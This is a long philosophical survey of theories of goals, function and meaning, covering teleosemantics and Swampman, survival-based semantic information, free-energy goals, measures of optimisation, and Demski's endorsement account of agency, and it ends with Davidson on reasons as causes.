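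Human desires are harder to explain this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who wants to dance around a magnolia tree wearing two carrots for horns. Probably nobody has ever wanted this before, so the desire can't have been selected for its past effects. The desire for rain tomorrow raises a different problem, because it can't help to bring the rain. Papineau can reply that we get the concepts of dancing, trees and rain from simpler desires and beliefs, then combine them in new ways. But he would need to explain why some desires get their content as a whole and others get it from their parts.

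### The frog

A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In a pond this is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at a moving lead pellet. A frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake if the state in its brain means "fly" or "food", but not if it means "small dark moving thing".

Jerry Fodor argued that selection can't determine whether a frog's snapping is aimed at flies or at small dark things. If the small dark things in the frog's habitat were always flies, snapping at either was equally useful. The usual reply is that the heart's pumping and thumping also occur together, but only the pumping helped hearts to spread.

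Frogs got fed by responding to small dark things, and they survived because those things were food, so past selection doesn't settle whether the response is for catching small dark things or for catching food. Neander gives the example of a gene that alters an antelope's haemoglobin. The antelope takes up more oxygen, so it can graze on higher ground, eat better and leave more offspring. All of these effects helped the gene to spread and so explain its presence, which means that past selection doesn't single out one of them as the gene's purpose.

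Millikan says the frog's state means food, because the prey-catching system's use of that state fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them. Critics reply that using it also helped only when the fly carried no disease and no crow was nearby, and it seems absurd to include those conditions in what the state means.

Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to make a related objection. A mutation lets them see red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to look at it. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state that red causes in the kimu means that there are no snorf in that direction. But if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would walk up to it. Millikan accepts the result and replies that a state needn't represent what causes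 it, just as a tortoise's state can represent that something is nutritious even though the tortoise can't see that it is.

Neander holds that a perceptual state represents what the visual system was selected to respond to. The frog's visual system never responded to nutrition, so it can't have been selected for doing so, and the frog's state therefore represents something small, dark and moving. Frogs can still make mistakes on this account, since one with a damaged thalamus will attack an experimenter's hand. Neander's account also gives the more natural answer for the kimu, that their perceptual state represents red.

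Neander's account seems better than Millikan's for vision, and she argues that it gives scientists the contents they need to explain how frogs see. But it doesn't explain what the snapping is for. We could take the content of the perception from Neander and the goal from Millikan, and say that the frog sees a speck and snaps at it in order to eat.

That still leaves the rest of the chain, since eating mattered to selection only because it led to offspring. Dennett thinks there need not be a fact about exactly what a frog's state represents, and Papineau agrees for creatures without separate beliefs and desires. This is fairly easy to accept for frogs but much harder for people, who may want sex but not children, even though selection presumably favoured the desire for sex partly because it led to children.

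### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman goes to Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody notices the difference. Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts, because it has never encountered the things it seems to think about.

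Millikan had used a similar double in her 1984 book, but she was more concerned with its lack of ancestors. The double's heart isn't a copy of earlier hearts, so pumping isn't its function. By the same reasoning, the double has no beliefs or desires. Swampman will go to the refrigerator when his stomach is empty, but he isn't trying to get food.

It seems odd to deny that Swampman has goals if goals help us predict what something will do. The intentional stance would predict Swampman's behaviour as well as it predicted Davidson's, and MEG would give the two the same score for any utility function.

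In 1989 Millikan compared Swampman-like cases to fool's gold, which isn't gold even though competent speakers may take it for gold. She offered her definition as a theory of what purposes are, like the discovery that water is H2O, not as an account of how people use the word. In the real world, anything as well organised as a human body has the right history, so its organisation is excellent evidence of purpose. But being well organised isn't what having a purpose is, just as turning litmus paper red is excellent evidence of acidity but isn't what acidity is.

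Neander's reply is similar. She argues that in nature only natural selection or a designer produces things that look so intricately designed, so we habitually infer functions from appearances, and this habit misleads us about imaginary cases. Dretske tried to weaken the intuition by imagining that a storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a copy of his old Tercel, except that the part resembling a fuel gauge doesn't respond to the amount of fuel. We might want to call the gauge broken, but nobody made it to measure anything.

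Millikan's *On Swampkinds* argues that the dispute is not only about words, because science needs kinds whose members resemble each other for a reason. Humans resemble each other because they inherit genes from a common pool that selection keeps fairly stable. Swampman resembles Davidson because they have the same physical structure, but nothing connects him to humans in general. We can infer that Swampman salivates only because Davidson did, not from any law about humans and swamp people. Neander adds that biologists define species by descent, which excludes Swampman from ours.

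These replies show that a historical definition can be scientifically respectable, but not that psychology needs one. We could predict what Swampman would do next using everything we know about Davidson, including what Davidson wanted. The replies are also harder to accept if Swampman is conscious. If his brain gives him a sensation of red, it presumably *seems* to him that something is red, and that looks like a state with content. Dretske avoids this problem by denying that Swampman is conscious.

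*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* looks for a compromise by requiring only that content depend on structures whose *continued* presence has the kind of cause that gives things functions. Swampman's heart may meet this condition after a few minutes, since it is still there partly because it has been pumping.

### Staying alive

If what a heart does now can explain why it is still there a minute later, perhaps we can define its purpose without referring to its ancestors. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define meaning by what helps a system keep existing. They wanted a definition that also applied to things natural selection didn't produce, such as an artificial organism or a hurricane.

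They begin with *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. If cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse's brain always records which, the brain has one bit of information about the cheese. To find out whether this information means anything to the mouse, they break the correlation and leave everything else alone. They then compare how the mouse fares with and without it after some period. The main definitions are:

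- *Viability* is a number for how far the system still exists at the end of the period. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use minus the entropy of its possible states, because living things occupy only a tiny fraction of the arrangements their atoms could take.
- The *value of information* is the viability with the correlations intact, minus the viability with all of them scrambled.
- The amount of *semantic information* is the smallest amount of mutual information that can remain without changing the viability.
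- The *semantic content* of a state is the probability of each condition of the environment, given that state, when only those necessary correlations remain.

Suppose the mouse's brain also records whether the wall is red or blue, which are equally likely, so that it holds two bits of information in total. The mouse goes where its brain has recorded the cheese to be, and it dies if it doesn't eat. For simplicity, we count a living mouse as having one possible state and a dead mouse as having 1,024 equally likely ones.

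With the record intact, the mouse always lives, so the entropy is 0. If we scramble everything, the mouse finds the cheese half the time, so the entropy is 1 bit for whether it is alive, plus an average of 5 bits for which dead state it is in (half of log₂ 1,024). The value of the information is therefore 6 bits. Scrambling only the colour of the wall doesn't change the entropy, so one of the two bits is meaningful.

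Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulated an agent that starts in the middle of five places and knows which of them contains food, which takes 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat from one place away, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the middle three, and only 1.37 bits are meaningful. The information increases the agent's viability by 22.1 bits after five steps.

Swapping rocks between fields hardly affects how many of them last the year, so the information in a rock has almost no value. This result is better than MEG's, which gave the stone the maximum score for staying put. Moving a hurricane to another stretch of warm ocean also makes little difference to its state an hour later. But a bird that has hidden its winter food will probably starve if moved to another forest.

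Under this definition, Swampman acquires meaningful information as soon as he looks around, even though he has no ancestors, because he would soon walk in front of a car if we scrambled what his eyes took in.

The choice of viability function matters a great deal. Suppose a mouse knows where the cheese is and always runs away from it. With its record of the cheese's location intact, the mouse always dies, and the entropy is 10 bits. Scrambling the record reduces the entropy to 6 bits, so the value of the information is −4. But if all dead mice ended up in the same state, the entropy would be 0 with the record intact and 1 bit with it scrambled. The information would then have a value of +1, even though it kills the mouse every time.

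Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that entropy can be low even when a system is unlikely to survive. We could use the probability of survival instead, which gives −½ in both versions of the example. But they point out that we would then have to specify exactly which states count as alive, which would be extremely difficult even for a bacterium.

They also say that negative value lets their theory account for misrepresentation, which seems only partly right. One mouse may run the wrong way because a mirror has reversed its record of where the cheese is, and another may have an accurate record and avoid cheese. In both mice, each brain state correlates with one position of the cheese and sends the mouse to the other side. The definitions therefore don't distinguish the two mice, so negative value shows that the information does harm but not whether the mouse misrepresents the cheese's position.

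### Goals as predictions

Another account, from theoretical neuroscience, represents a goal as a probability distribution over what the agent will observe. The agent acts to make its observations match that distribution. Levine gives the example of a creature whose goal distribution puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C. Being cold is surprising relative to this goal, so the creature puts on a coat.

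The agent scores each policy π by its *expected free energy*, and chooses one with a low score:

F(π) = Σ_t E[−log g(x_t)] − Σ_t I(z_t; x_t)

Here g is the goal distribution, x_t is the observation at time t, and z_t is the state of the world, which the agent can't see directly. The first part is the average surprise of the expected observations. The second is how much the agent expects to learn about the world from them. Both use the agent's own model, so a man who believes dancing brings rain can dance in order to see rain.

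For example, suppose g assigns probability 0.99 to feeling warm and 0.01 to feeling cold. If the creature expects to be warm with probability 0.95 in a coat and 0.4 without one, the average surprise is about 0.35 bits with the coat and 3.99 without. If its feelings reveal its temperature exactly, they provide 0.29 bits of information with the coat and 0.97 without. Subtracting the information from the surprise gives the coat a much better score, 0.06 compared with 3.02 for going without.

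The creature gets the lowest possible score in this example, 0, by being cold one time in a hundred. If it were certain to be warm, it would score slightly worse, at 0.014, because it would learn nothing from its feelings. It's odd to say that a creature that wants to be warm would prefer to be cold occasionally.

An older objection is that an agent that minimises surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. This would follow if the agent measured surprise against its own predictions. Levine explains that the usual answer is to have the agent measure surprise against g instead and also value information.

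But this makes it easy to find goals everywhere. Whatever a system does, we can call the distribution of its resulting observations its goal. A stone's goal would give probability 1 to staying where it is, and the stone would fulfil it perfectly. Levine notes that any bounded utility function over observations can be written as a goal distribution, apart from an added constant. We can therefore use the formula to work out how an agent with a given goal should act, but it places almost no limit on which goal we may attribute to the agent. To exclude the stone, we would need a further test, such as whether it would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

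Defining goals over observations also leaves some out. Someone who works to be remembered after death isn't trying to make any observation come true.

### Pursuing something at the cost of one's life

A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. On Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition, the information that guides the bee to the intruder has negative value, because the bee would be more likely to survive without it. Their own example of negative value is a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it, which they call pathological, but the bee isn't malfunctioning when it stings.

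We could treat the whole colony as the system, since the sting helps the colony to survive and the definitions leave the choice of system to the researcher. It's less clear what larger system we could choose for a man who runs into a burning building to save a stranger. The measure also can't distinguish a man who drinks poison thinking it is water from one who drinks it because he wants to die, because both would have lived longer if they hadn't known where the glass was.

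Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that agents almost always need to stay in existence to achieve anything else over time. That is a good reason to expect agents to preserve themselves. But it makes survival a means to their goals, and we can't infer those goals from the means alone.

The free-energy account can describe the bee because the formula allows g to favour observations that lead to death. Requiring g to favour survival would limit the goals we could attribute to the stone, but it would also misdescribe the bee.

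Selection explains the bee better. Stinging spread because it protected the bee's relatives, who carried many of the same genes, so its function is to defend the colony even though it kills the bee. The man in the burning building, the smoker and the man who wants to die are harder to explain, because selection is unlikely to have favoured their particular desires for the effects those desires produce. Papineau's best answer is again that people combine concepts that got their contents from simpler desires. In that case, history explains what the rescuer's thoughts of fire and strangers are about, but something in the rescuer himself has to make saving this stranger his goal.

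## Agency as seen by an observer who would adopt the agent's choices

Like natural selection, the man at the burning building fits means to ends when he looks for the quickest way in. Abram Demski's essay *Meaning and Agency* (2023) keeps the main idea of teleosemantics but lets any process of this kind determine content. On his view, a symbol means whatever some person, community or process has optimised it to correspond to. He therefore needs an account of optimising, which he builds by asking when an observer would be willing to adopt the agent's choices as her own.

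### What a liar's words mean

Demski starts from a common analysis of communication, in which a message's meaning is the information a rational listener gets from it. He thinks this leaves something out, because every observation carries information. For example, a man's remark about the weather may reveal where he grew up, but that isn't what the remark means.

The problem is clearest when people misuse words. Some speakers confuse "imply" with "infer", so a listener who hears either word should give some probability to the other meaning. Likewise, anyone who hears "I am very wealthy" should allow for the chance that the speaker is lying. If meaning includes all these possibilities, we can't separate the literal meaning of a sentence from whatever a listener might guess from it, and it becomes hard to define a lie.

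Demski answers that speakers take care to keep words accurate. They correct each other, write dictionaries, publish articles about common mistakes and discourage lying. The literal meaning of a word is what speakers are trying to make the word match. The confusion of "imply" with "infer" isn't part of the meaning of either word, because people work against it.

A liar who claims to be wealthy chooses his words for their effect on the audience. He isn't trying to make them accurate, so on this account he gives them no meaning. They mean that he is wealthy only because of the efforts of other speakers. Demski accepts that this conflicts with the common-sense view that the liar does mean he is wealthy.

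One commenter on the essay points out that economists have studied lying within the older rival theory. In their models, the apparent result that nobody can lie depends on assuming that all players are rational and know each other's options and preferences. So the rival theory may be more useful for understanding lying than Demski suggests.

Different groups can also try to maintain different meanings for the same word, as when scientists try to reserve "theory" for one use while other speakers keep using it in other ways. Demski concludes that meaning is always relative to a person, a community or some other optimising process. When a detective says she has a theory, we can ask what she means by the word and what scientists would mean by it, but there is no further question of what it really means.

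### The friend who drives to the airport

Demski borrows an example about a visitor to a strange city whose friend drives him to the airport. The visitor can't predict any of her turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to measure this kind of achievement. We rank the possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, and count how many are at least as good as the one that happened:

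optimisation power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one)

Suppose the drive has six junctions, each with a choice of left or right, so there are 64 possible routes. If only two of them, including the friend's, reach the airport at least as quickly as she does, her optimisation power is log₂(64/2), or 5 bits. If she takes a slower route, and 16 of the 64 are at least as fast, it is 2 bits. When some outcomes are more likely than others to begin with, we add up the probabilities of those at least as good as the one she achieves, instead of counting them.

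Yudkowsky treats a high figure as evidence of an optimiser, since a driver who turned at random would do as well as the friend only once in 32 trips. A commenter objected that we also need to know what an optimiser would have achieved. If we were sure that any optimiser would manage at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits would be evidence against one, even though a result that good would happen by chance only once in 1,024 attempts. Yudkowsky adds that there must be no better description that leaves optimising out. For example, we can describe a coin that always comes up heads without saying that it wants heads.

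Demski objects to the baseline. Yudkowsky measures how improbable the outcome would be without any optimisation, but that isn't the probability the visitor actually assigns. He expects to reach the airport whichever way his friend turns, because he trusts her to turn the right way. He therefore considers a quick arrival nearly certain, so it would count for almost 0 bits. To get 5 bits, he has to ignore the fact that she knows the city but still take into account the roads, the car and the fact that someone is steering.

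People can often do this, but Demski suspects that a general procedure would need some way of detecting agents to determine what to forget. If so, we can use the measure to assess how powerful an agent is only after we have found the agent by other means.

A commenter replied that forgetting the agent doesn't seem so strange. To judge how competent a friend is, we can imagine a typical person in her place. The commenter added that sometimes we don't know about the agent beforehand, as when someone climbs a hill expecting forest and sees a grid of suburban houses. Demski agreed that people make such comparisons, but doubted that anyone could formalize them satisfactorily without an agent detector. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, assumes a default distribution, such as what we expect to happen if we do nothing. That works for measuring our own actions, but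 to apply it to an ant colony, someone must first decide what doing nothing would mean for the colony.

### Systems that return to a target

Another way to avoid the baseline is to stop separating the agent from its surroundings. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from a large set of starting states (its *basin of attraction*) into a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way.

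One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still ends up at 1.414. Another is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back the next day. Billiard balls fail the test, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. So does a satellite, which stays in whatever new orbit we push it into.

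A bottle cap fails for a different reason. It keeps the water in the bottle when the water could be in many other places. But the water starts in the bottle, so the target set is no smaller than the basin of attraction, and a molecule placed outside shows no tendency to return.

Flint looks at whether the system recovers from disturbances, whereas Yudkowsky looks at how improbable the outcome is. Flint also doesn't have to say which part does the optimising. A tree cut off at the base regrows, but no single part of it is responsible for the growth. Daniel Filan had asked whether a man's liver optimises for making money, given that he couldn't earn any without it. Flint answers that the man and the economy together form an optimising system, and that we needn't expect any one organ in it to be the optimiser.

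The drawback is that many things qualify, including a ball in a valley, which is a weak optimising system. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system becomes more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. Flint doesn't claim that every optimising system has goals, and he classes the tree as one that isn't a goal-directed agent. He describes a property called *retargetability* that might help to distinguish goal-directed agents from other optimising systems. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it take the ball somewhere else, but no tiny change to the ball or the valley would do that.

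One commenter argues that the definition covers too much, because an epidemic also tends towards a particular result, and that agents differ in being able to learn which environment they are in. Another argues that it covers too little, because a program that finds the minimum of a function in a single algebraic step seems to be optimising but has no intermediate states from which to recover.

Demski's other reservations are that the definition suits a continuing goal, such as being president, better than a dated one, such as becoming president in 2030, and that it depends on how the system would respond to disturbances that may never happen. He wanted a definition based on how an observer sees the system, partly because he was interested in when we should trust an optimiser, not only in how well it does its job.

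### Endorsing a belief

Alice and Bob each think that a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails. After the toss, Bob gets a quick look at it and Alice doesn't. Suppose a quick look is right 99% of the time, so that Bob now gives a probability of 0.99 to whichever side he thinks he saw. Alice doesn't know what he saw. But if she supposes that he gives 0.99 to heads, the probability that she should give to heads is:

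(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99

This is the same as Bob's. Demski says that Alice *endorses* Bob's belief about the coin, meaning that she would take it as her own if she knew it. With P₁ for Alice's probabilities, P₂ for Bob's, and X for the claim that the coin landed heads, the condition is:

P₁(X | "P₂(X) = p") = p

Alice can endorse Bob even if he is fallible and doesn't already agree with her. The endorsement runs in only one direction, so knowing that Alice's probability is 0.5 gives Bob no reason to change his from 0.99. Demski considers this asymmetry important because we could never improve our opinions if we could endorse only people who already shared them.

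The quotation marks are there because Alice has to work out Bob's probabilities by interpreting some fact about the world, such as a state of his brain or a mark he makes on paper. If she read his marks the wrong way round, she would think he gave heads a probability of 0.99 when he really gave it 0.01. Her own probability for heads would then be 0.01, so she wouldn't endorse the belief she had attributed to him.

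In reply to a commenter, Demski distinguishes endorsement from *deference*, which is how Alice would actually change her mind on hearing Bob's opinion. The two can differ because people don't always react to news as they expected to. He prefers to define agency through endorsement because Alice can know her present conditional probabilities, including those conditioned on things she will never find out.

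### From beliefs to choices

The next step is from probabilities to estimates. If V is any quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall, Alice endorses Bob's estimate when:

E₁(V | "E₂(V) = x") = x

E₁ and E₂ are the averages that Alice and Bob expect. The condition for beliefs is a special case in which V is 1 if the coin landed heads and 0 if it didn't.

Estimates don't work for every decision. Suppose a prize is behind one of three doors, numbered 1 to 3. If Bob's estimate of the winning number is 2, he may be confident about door 2, or he may have no idea. So Demski has Alice endorse Bob's *choice*. He writes C₁ for the method by which Alice chooses from a set of options A, given a utility function and her beliefs, and C₂ for Bob's method. Alice endorses Bob as optimising a utility function U₂ when:

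C₁(A, U₂, P₁ | "C₂(A, U₂, P₂) = a") = a

In words, Alice would choose a too if she wanted what U₂ describes and knew that Bob had chosen a, though she doesn't actually have to share that goal.

Demski calls this *selection endorsement* when the value of a choice depends only on the choice itself. For example, Bob might be looking for the shortest route round twenty towns when he and Alice both have a table of all the distances. The simplest assumption is that Alice picks the option with the highest expected utility, which Demski used in an earlier version of the essay. But this gives Alice unlimited computing power, so she would already know the shortest route. She would reject Bob's if it was a mile too long, although finding it might have taken great skill. If her computing power is limited, as Bob's is, she may well do best to use his route.

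He calls it *control endorsement* when the value also depends on the rest of the world, so that U₂ takes both a state of the world and an action. This is his formal version of the intentional stance. If Alice control-endorses Bob as optimising something, she sees him as an agent who pursues it. The probabilities are Alice's actual beliefs, so she never has to imagine the world without Bob.

We can often describe the same system in terms of either control or selection. We can say that a thermostat controls the temperature of a house, which depends on the weather. Or we can say that it selects "on" or "off" according to a more complicated utility function that already includes its estimate of the temperature. The second description moves the thermostat's beliefs into its preferences, so Demski expects the first to be simpler for anything that is good at control.

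Endorsing a belief is also a kind of control endorsement. Suppose Alice has to name a probability p for heads and loses (1 − p)² if the coin landed heads and p² if it didn't. If her real probability is q, her expected loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. So if Alice learns Bob's probability, she will name the same number exactly when she adopts it as her own belief. Demski uses this to connect agency with meaning. We see something as meaningful when we endorse it as optimising for accuracy.

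However, if this were the only test, tree rings would be meaningful. Anyone who wanted to state a tree's age accurately would adopt the number of rings, although nobody optimised the rings to match the age. A gullible listener would also adopt the liar's claim to be wealthy, even though the liar isn't trying to be accurate. So the formula captures what an observer is willing to rely on, which can differ from what a symbol's user was trying to do.

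### Judging by the observer's beliefs

Control endorsement gives an answer to the puzzle about the man with the umbrella. Suppose being dry with nothing to carry is worth 1, carrying an umbrella is worth 0.8 and getting wet is worth 0. Alice is in a windowless room and thinks the chance of rain is 0.1. On her own, she would go without an umbrella, which has an expected utility of 0.9. But if she learned that the man had looked outside and taken his umbrella, she would infer that it was raining and take one too. If he had left his behind, she would do the same. She therefore endorses him as trying to stay dry without needless trouble.

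Now suppose he wants to get soaked. If he takes the umbrella, Alice still infers that it is raining, but then someone who wanted to get soaked should leave the umbrella at home, so she doesn't endorse him as pursuing that goal. Explaining his choice by that goal requires an odd belief about umbrellas, which Alice doesn't share.

The same feature causes trouble when the agent really is mistaken. If Alice knows that the glass contains poison, she wouldn't drink it to quench her thirst, so she can't endorse the man who does. She also can't endorse the man who dances to bring rain, unless she believes the dance works. Demski suggests that Alice should judge from her prior, meaning her beliefs before she learned what she now knows. That helps with the poison, since she would have drunk from the glass too before she learned about it, but it helps with the dance only if she once thought the dance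 might work.

The definition can also count things as agents when they aren't. A walker lost in fog who wants to reach low ground would do well to follow a river, so he endorses the river as optimising for low ground. A stone that never moves qualifies even more easily, because anyone who wanted to stay in one place would also stay put. Demski says we perceive agency when something does better than we would. The stone doesn't, but it still qualifies because the formula only tests whether we would make the same choice. We could require that learning the choice sometimes changes Alice's mind, which would exclude the stone but not the river. Demski also suggests that simpler utility functions make for better interpretations, but this wouldn't exclude the river either, because wanting to reach low ground is about as simple as a goal can be.

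### Ranking agents

So far, endorsement is all or nothing. If Alice can't see where the cheese is, she would copy a mouse that finds it 80% of the time, but she would also copy one that finds it 60% of the time. Demski partly distinguishes the two mice by asking which one Alice would copy if she knew both their choices.

Suppose Bob and Carol each guess how a hidden coin landed. Bob is right three times in four and Carol 99 times in a hundred, and their mistakes are independent. Alice would copy either of them if she heard only one. When they disagree, either Carol is right and Bob is wrong, with probability 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.2475, or the reverse, with probability 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075. The odds are 33 to 1 for Carol. Alice therefore endorses Carol *given* Bob, but doesn't endorse Bob given Carol. In symbols, she endorses W given V when:

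argmax_a E₁[U(ω, a) | V = x and W = y] = y

The left side is the action with the highest expected utility once Alice knows that V's choice was x and W's was y, where ω is the state of the world. Demski hoped this would rank agents, at least partially, for any given utility function. A ranking has to be *transitive*, meaning that if Carol ranks above Bob and Bob above Dan, Carol ranks above Dan. He expected transitivity to hold but hadn't checked.

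A commenter showed that it doesn't. Bob and Carol are as before, with their guesses written as 0 or 1. Dan knows only whether Carol guessed the coin wrong, and he plays 1 exactly when she did.

| Alice knows the choices of | What she does |
|---|---|
| Bob and Dan | Copies Bob, because Dan's choice alone says nothing about the coin |
| Carol and Bob | Copies Carol, who is wrong less often |
| Carol and Dan | Copies Carol if Dan plays 0, and does the opposite of Carol if he plays 1 |

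So Alice endorses Bob given Dan and endorses Carol given Bob, but she doesn't endorse Carol given Dan, because one time in a hundred she can infer from Dan's choice that Carol is wrong. The commenter adds that a similar example works for probabilities.

Demski accepted the counterexample and wondered whether some other way of comparing agents would be transitive. The commenter thought the natural fix was to assume that the experts don't carry information about each other, but that full independence was probably too strong an assumption. If all the mistakes were independent, the ranking would work for guesses about a coin, since Alice would always side with whoever was right more often. But experts talk to one another and read the same reports, so the assumption would exclude many of the comparisons we care about.

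### Agents weaker than the observer

Another commenter asked whether Alice can recognise only agents at least as strong as she is. If she plays chess better than Bob, she won't copy his moves, so she won't endorse him as trying to win. Carol, who plays worse than Bob, would endorse him. But whether Bob is trying to win doesn't depend on who is observing him. Someone else made the same point about children, who are plainly agents even though adults do almost everything more competently.

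Yudkowsky had noticed something similar about his own measure. Some solutions are so obvious to people that finding them seems to take no intelligence, although a chimpanzee or a snail might never do so. Observers therefore use their own ability as the standard without realising it.

Demski replied that children pursuing their own goals surprise adults often enough to count as agents by his definition. An adult looking for a toy may well do best by watching where the child goes. He also replied that we can look for weaker agents by taking a smaller perspective, using probabilities that reflect less time, memory or data. Alice might ask whether she would copy Bob's move if she had only a second to look at the board.

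Another comment suggests changing the options instead. An adult picks up a cup more easily than a toddler does. But an adult who had to choose every joint angle or send each nerve signal separately would probably do worse than the toddler, so the toddler's movements are impressive at that level of detail.

These adjustments let us see the child and the weaker chess player as agents, but they also give us more freedom in choosing the observer. If we make Alice ignorant enough, she will learn something from almost anything, including the river. Demski thinks we should consider many perspectives, and suggests studying agents with limited resources by comparing them with similarly limited observers. The answer then depends on the perspective, so we still have to choose one before we can say whether Bob counts as an agent.

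### Trusting without copying

Belief endorsement resembles a principle of Bas van Fraassen's called *Reflection*, on which people should endorse their own future beliefs. Demski doesn't think they always should, since someone may know that she will be drunk tomorrow night. A commenter raised a more technical worry and proposed replacing endorsement with *total trust*. Alice totally trusts Bob if, for every quantity V and every threshold t:

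E₁(V | E₂(V) ≥ t) ≥ t

On learning that Bob's estimate is at least t, she makes hers at least t as well, but she needn't adopt his exact figure.

The idea comes from *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021), which aims to explain how we can defer to experts who doubt their own expertise. Suppose there are two possibilities, a and b, and we think them equally likely. If a is true, the expert gives it a probability of 0.9, and if b is true, she gives b a probability of 0.8. If we learn that she gives 0.9 to a, we can be certain of a, because she has that opinion only when a is true. Our probability for a would then be 1, not 0.9, so we don't endorse her belief. But we should be glad to let her bet for us. If we had to choose a side in an even £1 bet on which possibility is true, our expected winnings would be zero, while she would win every time.

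One earlier repair was to adopt the opinion the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak, because it allows us to defer to someone who gives a probability of only 0.2 to whichever possibility is true and would lose every such bet. They prove that total trust, by contrast, is equivalent to preferring to let the expert make any decision for us, provided she uses our utilities. It is also equivalent to expecting her estimates to be at least as accurate as ours on every reasonable measure.

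*Local Trust*, a later post on the same theory, applies it to a weather forecaster with no doubts about herself. Our own probability of rain is 40%, and her forecasts have the following record, as we see it:

| Her forecast | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | Always |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | Never |

If she says "75%", we should put the chance of rain at 70%, so we don't endorse her belief. But if we learn only that her forecast is *at least* 75%, we should put the chance at exactly 75%, because this includes the days when she is certain of rain, which raise the average. We would therefore let her decide whether to accept a bet on rain, although we would do better if we could hear her forecast and adjust it ourselves.

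For take-it-or-leave-it choices, control endorsement amounts to total trust. Suppose the forecaster has to accept or refuse a gamble with a payoff of V, and accepts if she expects it to pay at least 0. If Alice learns that the forecaster accepted, Alice learns only that E₂(V) ≥ 0. Alice would accept too if E₁(V | E₂(V) ≥ 0) ≥ 0, which is the condition for total trust with t = 0. The two differ when the choice reveals the forecaster's exact opinion, as it does when she has to name a probability.

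Total trust is therefore a better account than belief endorsement of when to rely on someone. But it doesn't help Alice see the child or the weaker chess player as an agent, because it requires her to expect their estimates to be at least as accurate as her own.

### What the essay leaves open

Alice may endorse a burglar as an excellent judge of which window to break without wanting anyone to break it. Demski calls it *absolute endorsement* when the goal is Alice's own. He speculates that if she absolutely endorsed all of Bob's actions, she should even be content to let him rewrite her program.

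Demski distinguishes endorsement from *legitimacy*. They differ roughly as what an agent happens to prefer differs from what is good. Correct proofs and careful science are legitimate ways to change someone's mind, and some drugs aren't. People may endorse the wrong things, and may be grateful years later for mathematics homework that felt like coercion at the time. Demski thinks we may in some sense want an AI system to aim at legitimacy, though we may be able to align it only to some form of endorsement. But he says anyone who built a superintelligent system to override what people endorse, in favour of the builder's own idea of legitimacy, would be behaving badly.

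Demski calls the essay a sketch of how one agent sees another. He hopes it will contribute to a *representation theorem*, which would show that anything meeting certain conditions must behave as though it had beliefs and a utility function. For now he takes the notion of belief from other theories, but he wants a later version to derive it, so that the observer and the agent she observes would be the same kind of thing.

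One commenter concluded that endorsement applies only to processes that we already take to have beliefs and act on them. That seems too strong for Bob, since his beliefs can start out as marks that Alice has to interpret. But it is true of Alice, because her probabilities and way of choosing appear in every formula and the definition assumes that she is an agent.

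## Goals as inner states, and the experiments on language models

Whether Alice would copy Bob depends on her as well as on him. But many philosophers think that what Bob wants depends only on the inner states that cause his actions. On this view, the effects of his actions and what he would have done in other circumstances are only evidence of his goal, much as a rash is evidence of measles.

### Having a reason and acting on it

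Donald Davidson, who imagined Swampman, gave the best-known argument for this view in a 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He held that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards a certain kind of action and believes that her action is of that kind. He called this attitude and belief together her *primary reason* and argued that it causes the action.

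Many philosophers were once convinced that reasons couldn't be causes, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives Davidson most of the credit for changing that view. His opponents thought that giving a reason explains an action by redescribing it. For example, a driver raises his arm as he comes to a turn, and we understand why once we learn that he is signalling.

Davidson agreed that we redescribe actions in this way, but he thought that redescription alone doesn't show which reason someone acted on. The driver knows that he ought to signal, so he has a reason to raise his arm. But if he raised it to wave to a friend, he didn't raise it *because* of that reason. Davidson argued that we can make sense of this "because" if the reason is a cause, and that his opponents had offered no other account of it.

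They had also objected that a cause must be separate from its effect, while a reason only gives a new description of the action. Davidson replied that we often describe events by their causes. Saying that a man was burned, for example, describes his injury by what caused it. He accepted that we can know why someone acted without knowing any scientific law connecting reasons with actions, but he denied that this makes the explanation any less causal.

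Two agents can act for different reasons and still behave identically however their environment is changed, which is a problem for anyone who wants to define goals by behaviour. Suppose two nephews visit their rich aunt every Sunday. Both are fond of her and both hope to inherit her money, but the first visits out of affection and the second out of greed. In each of them, the other motive would take over if the usual one failed, so both would still visit if the aunt left everything to charity or became unbearable. An experimenter could change anything about the aunt and see no difference in how the nephews behave.

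Real nephews would probably reveal their motives, perhaps by how closely they listened to her stories, but it is hard to believe that the difference between their motives *consists* in details like these.

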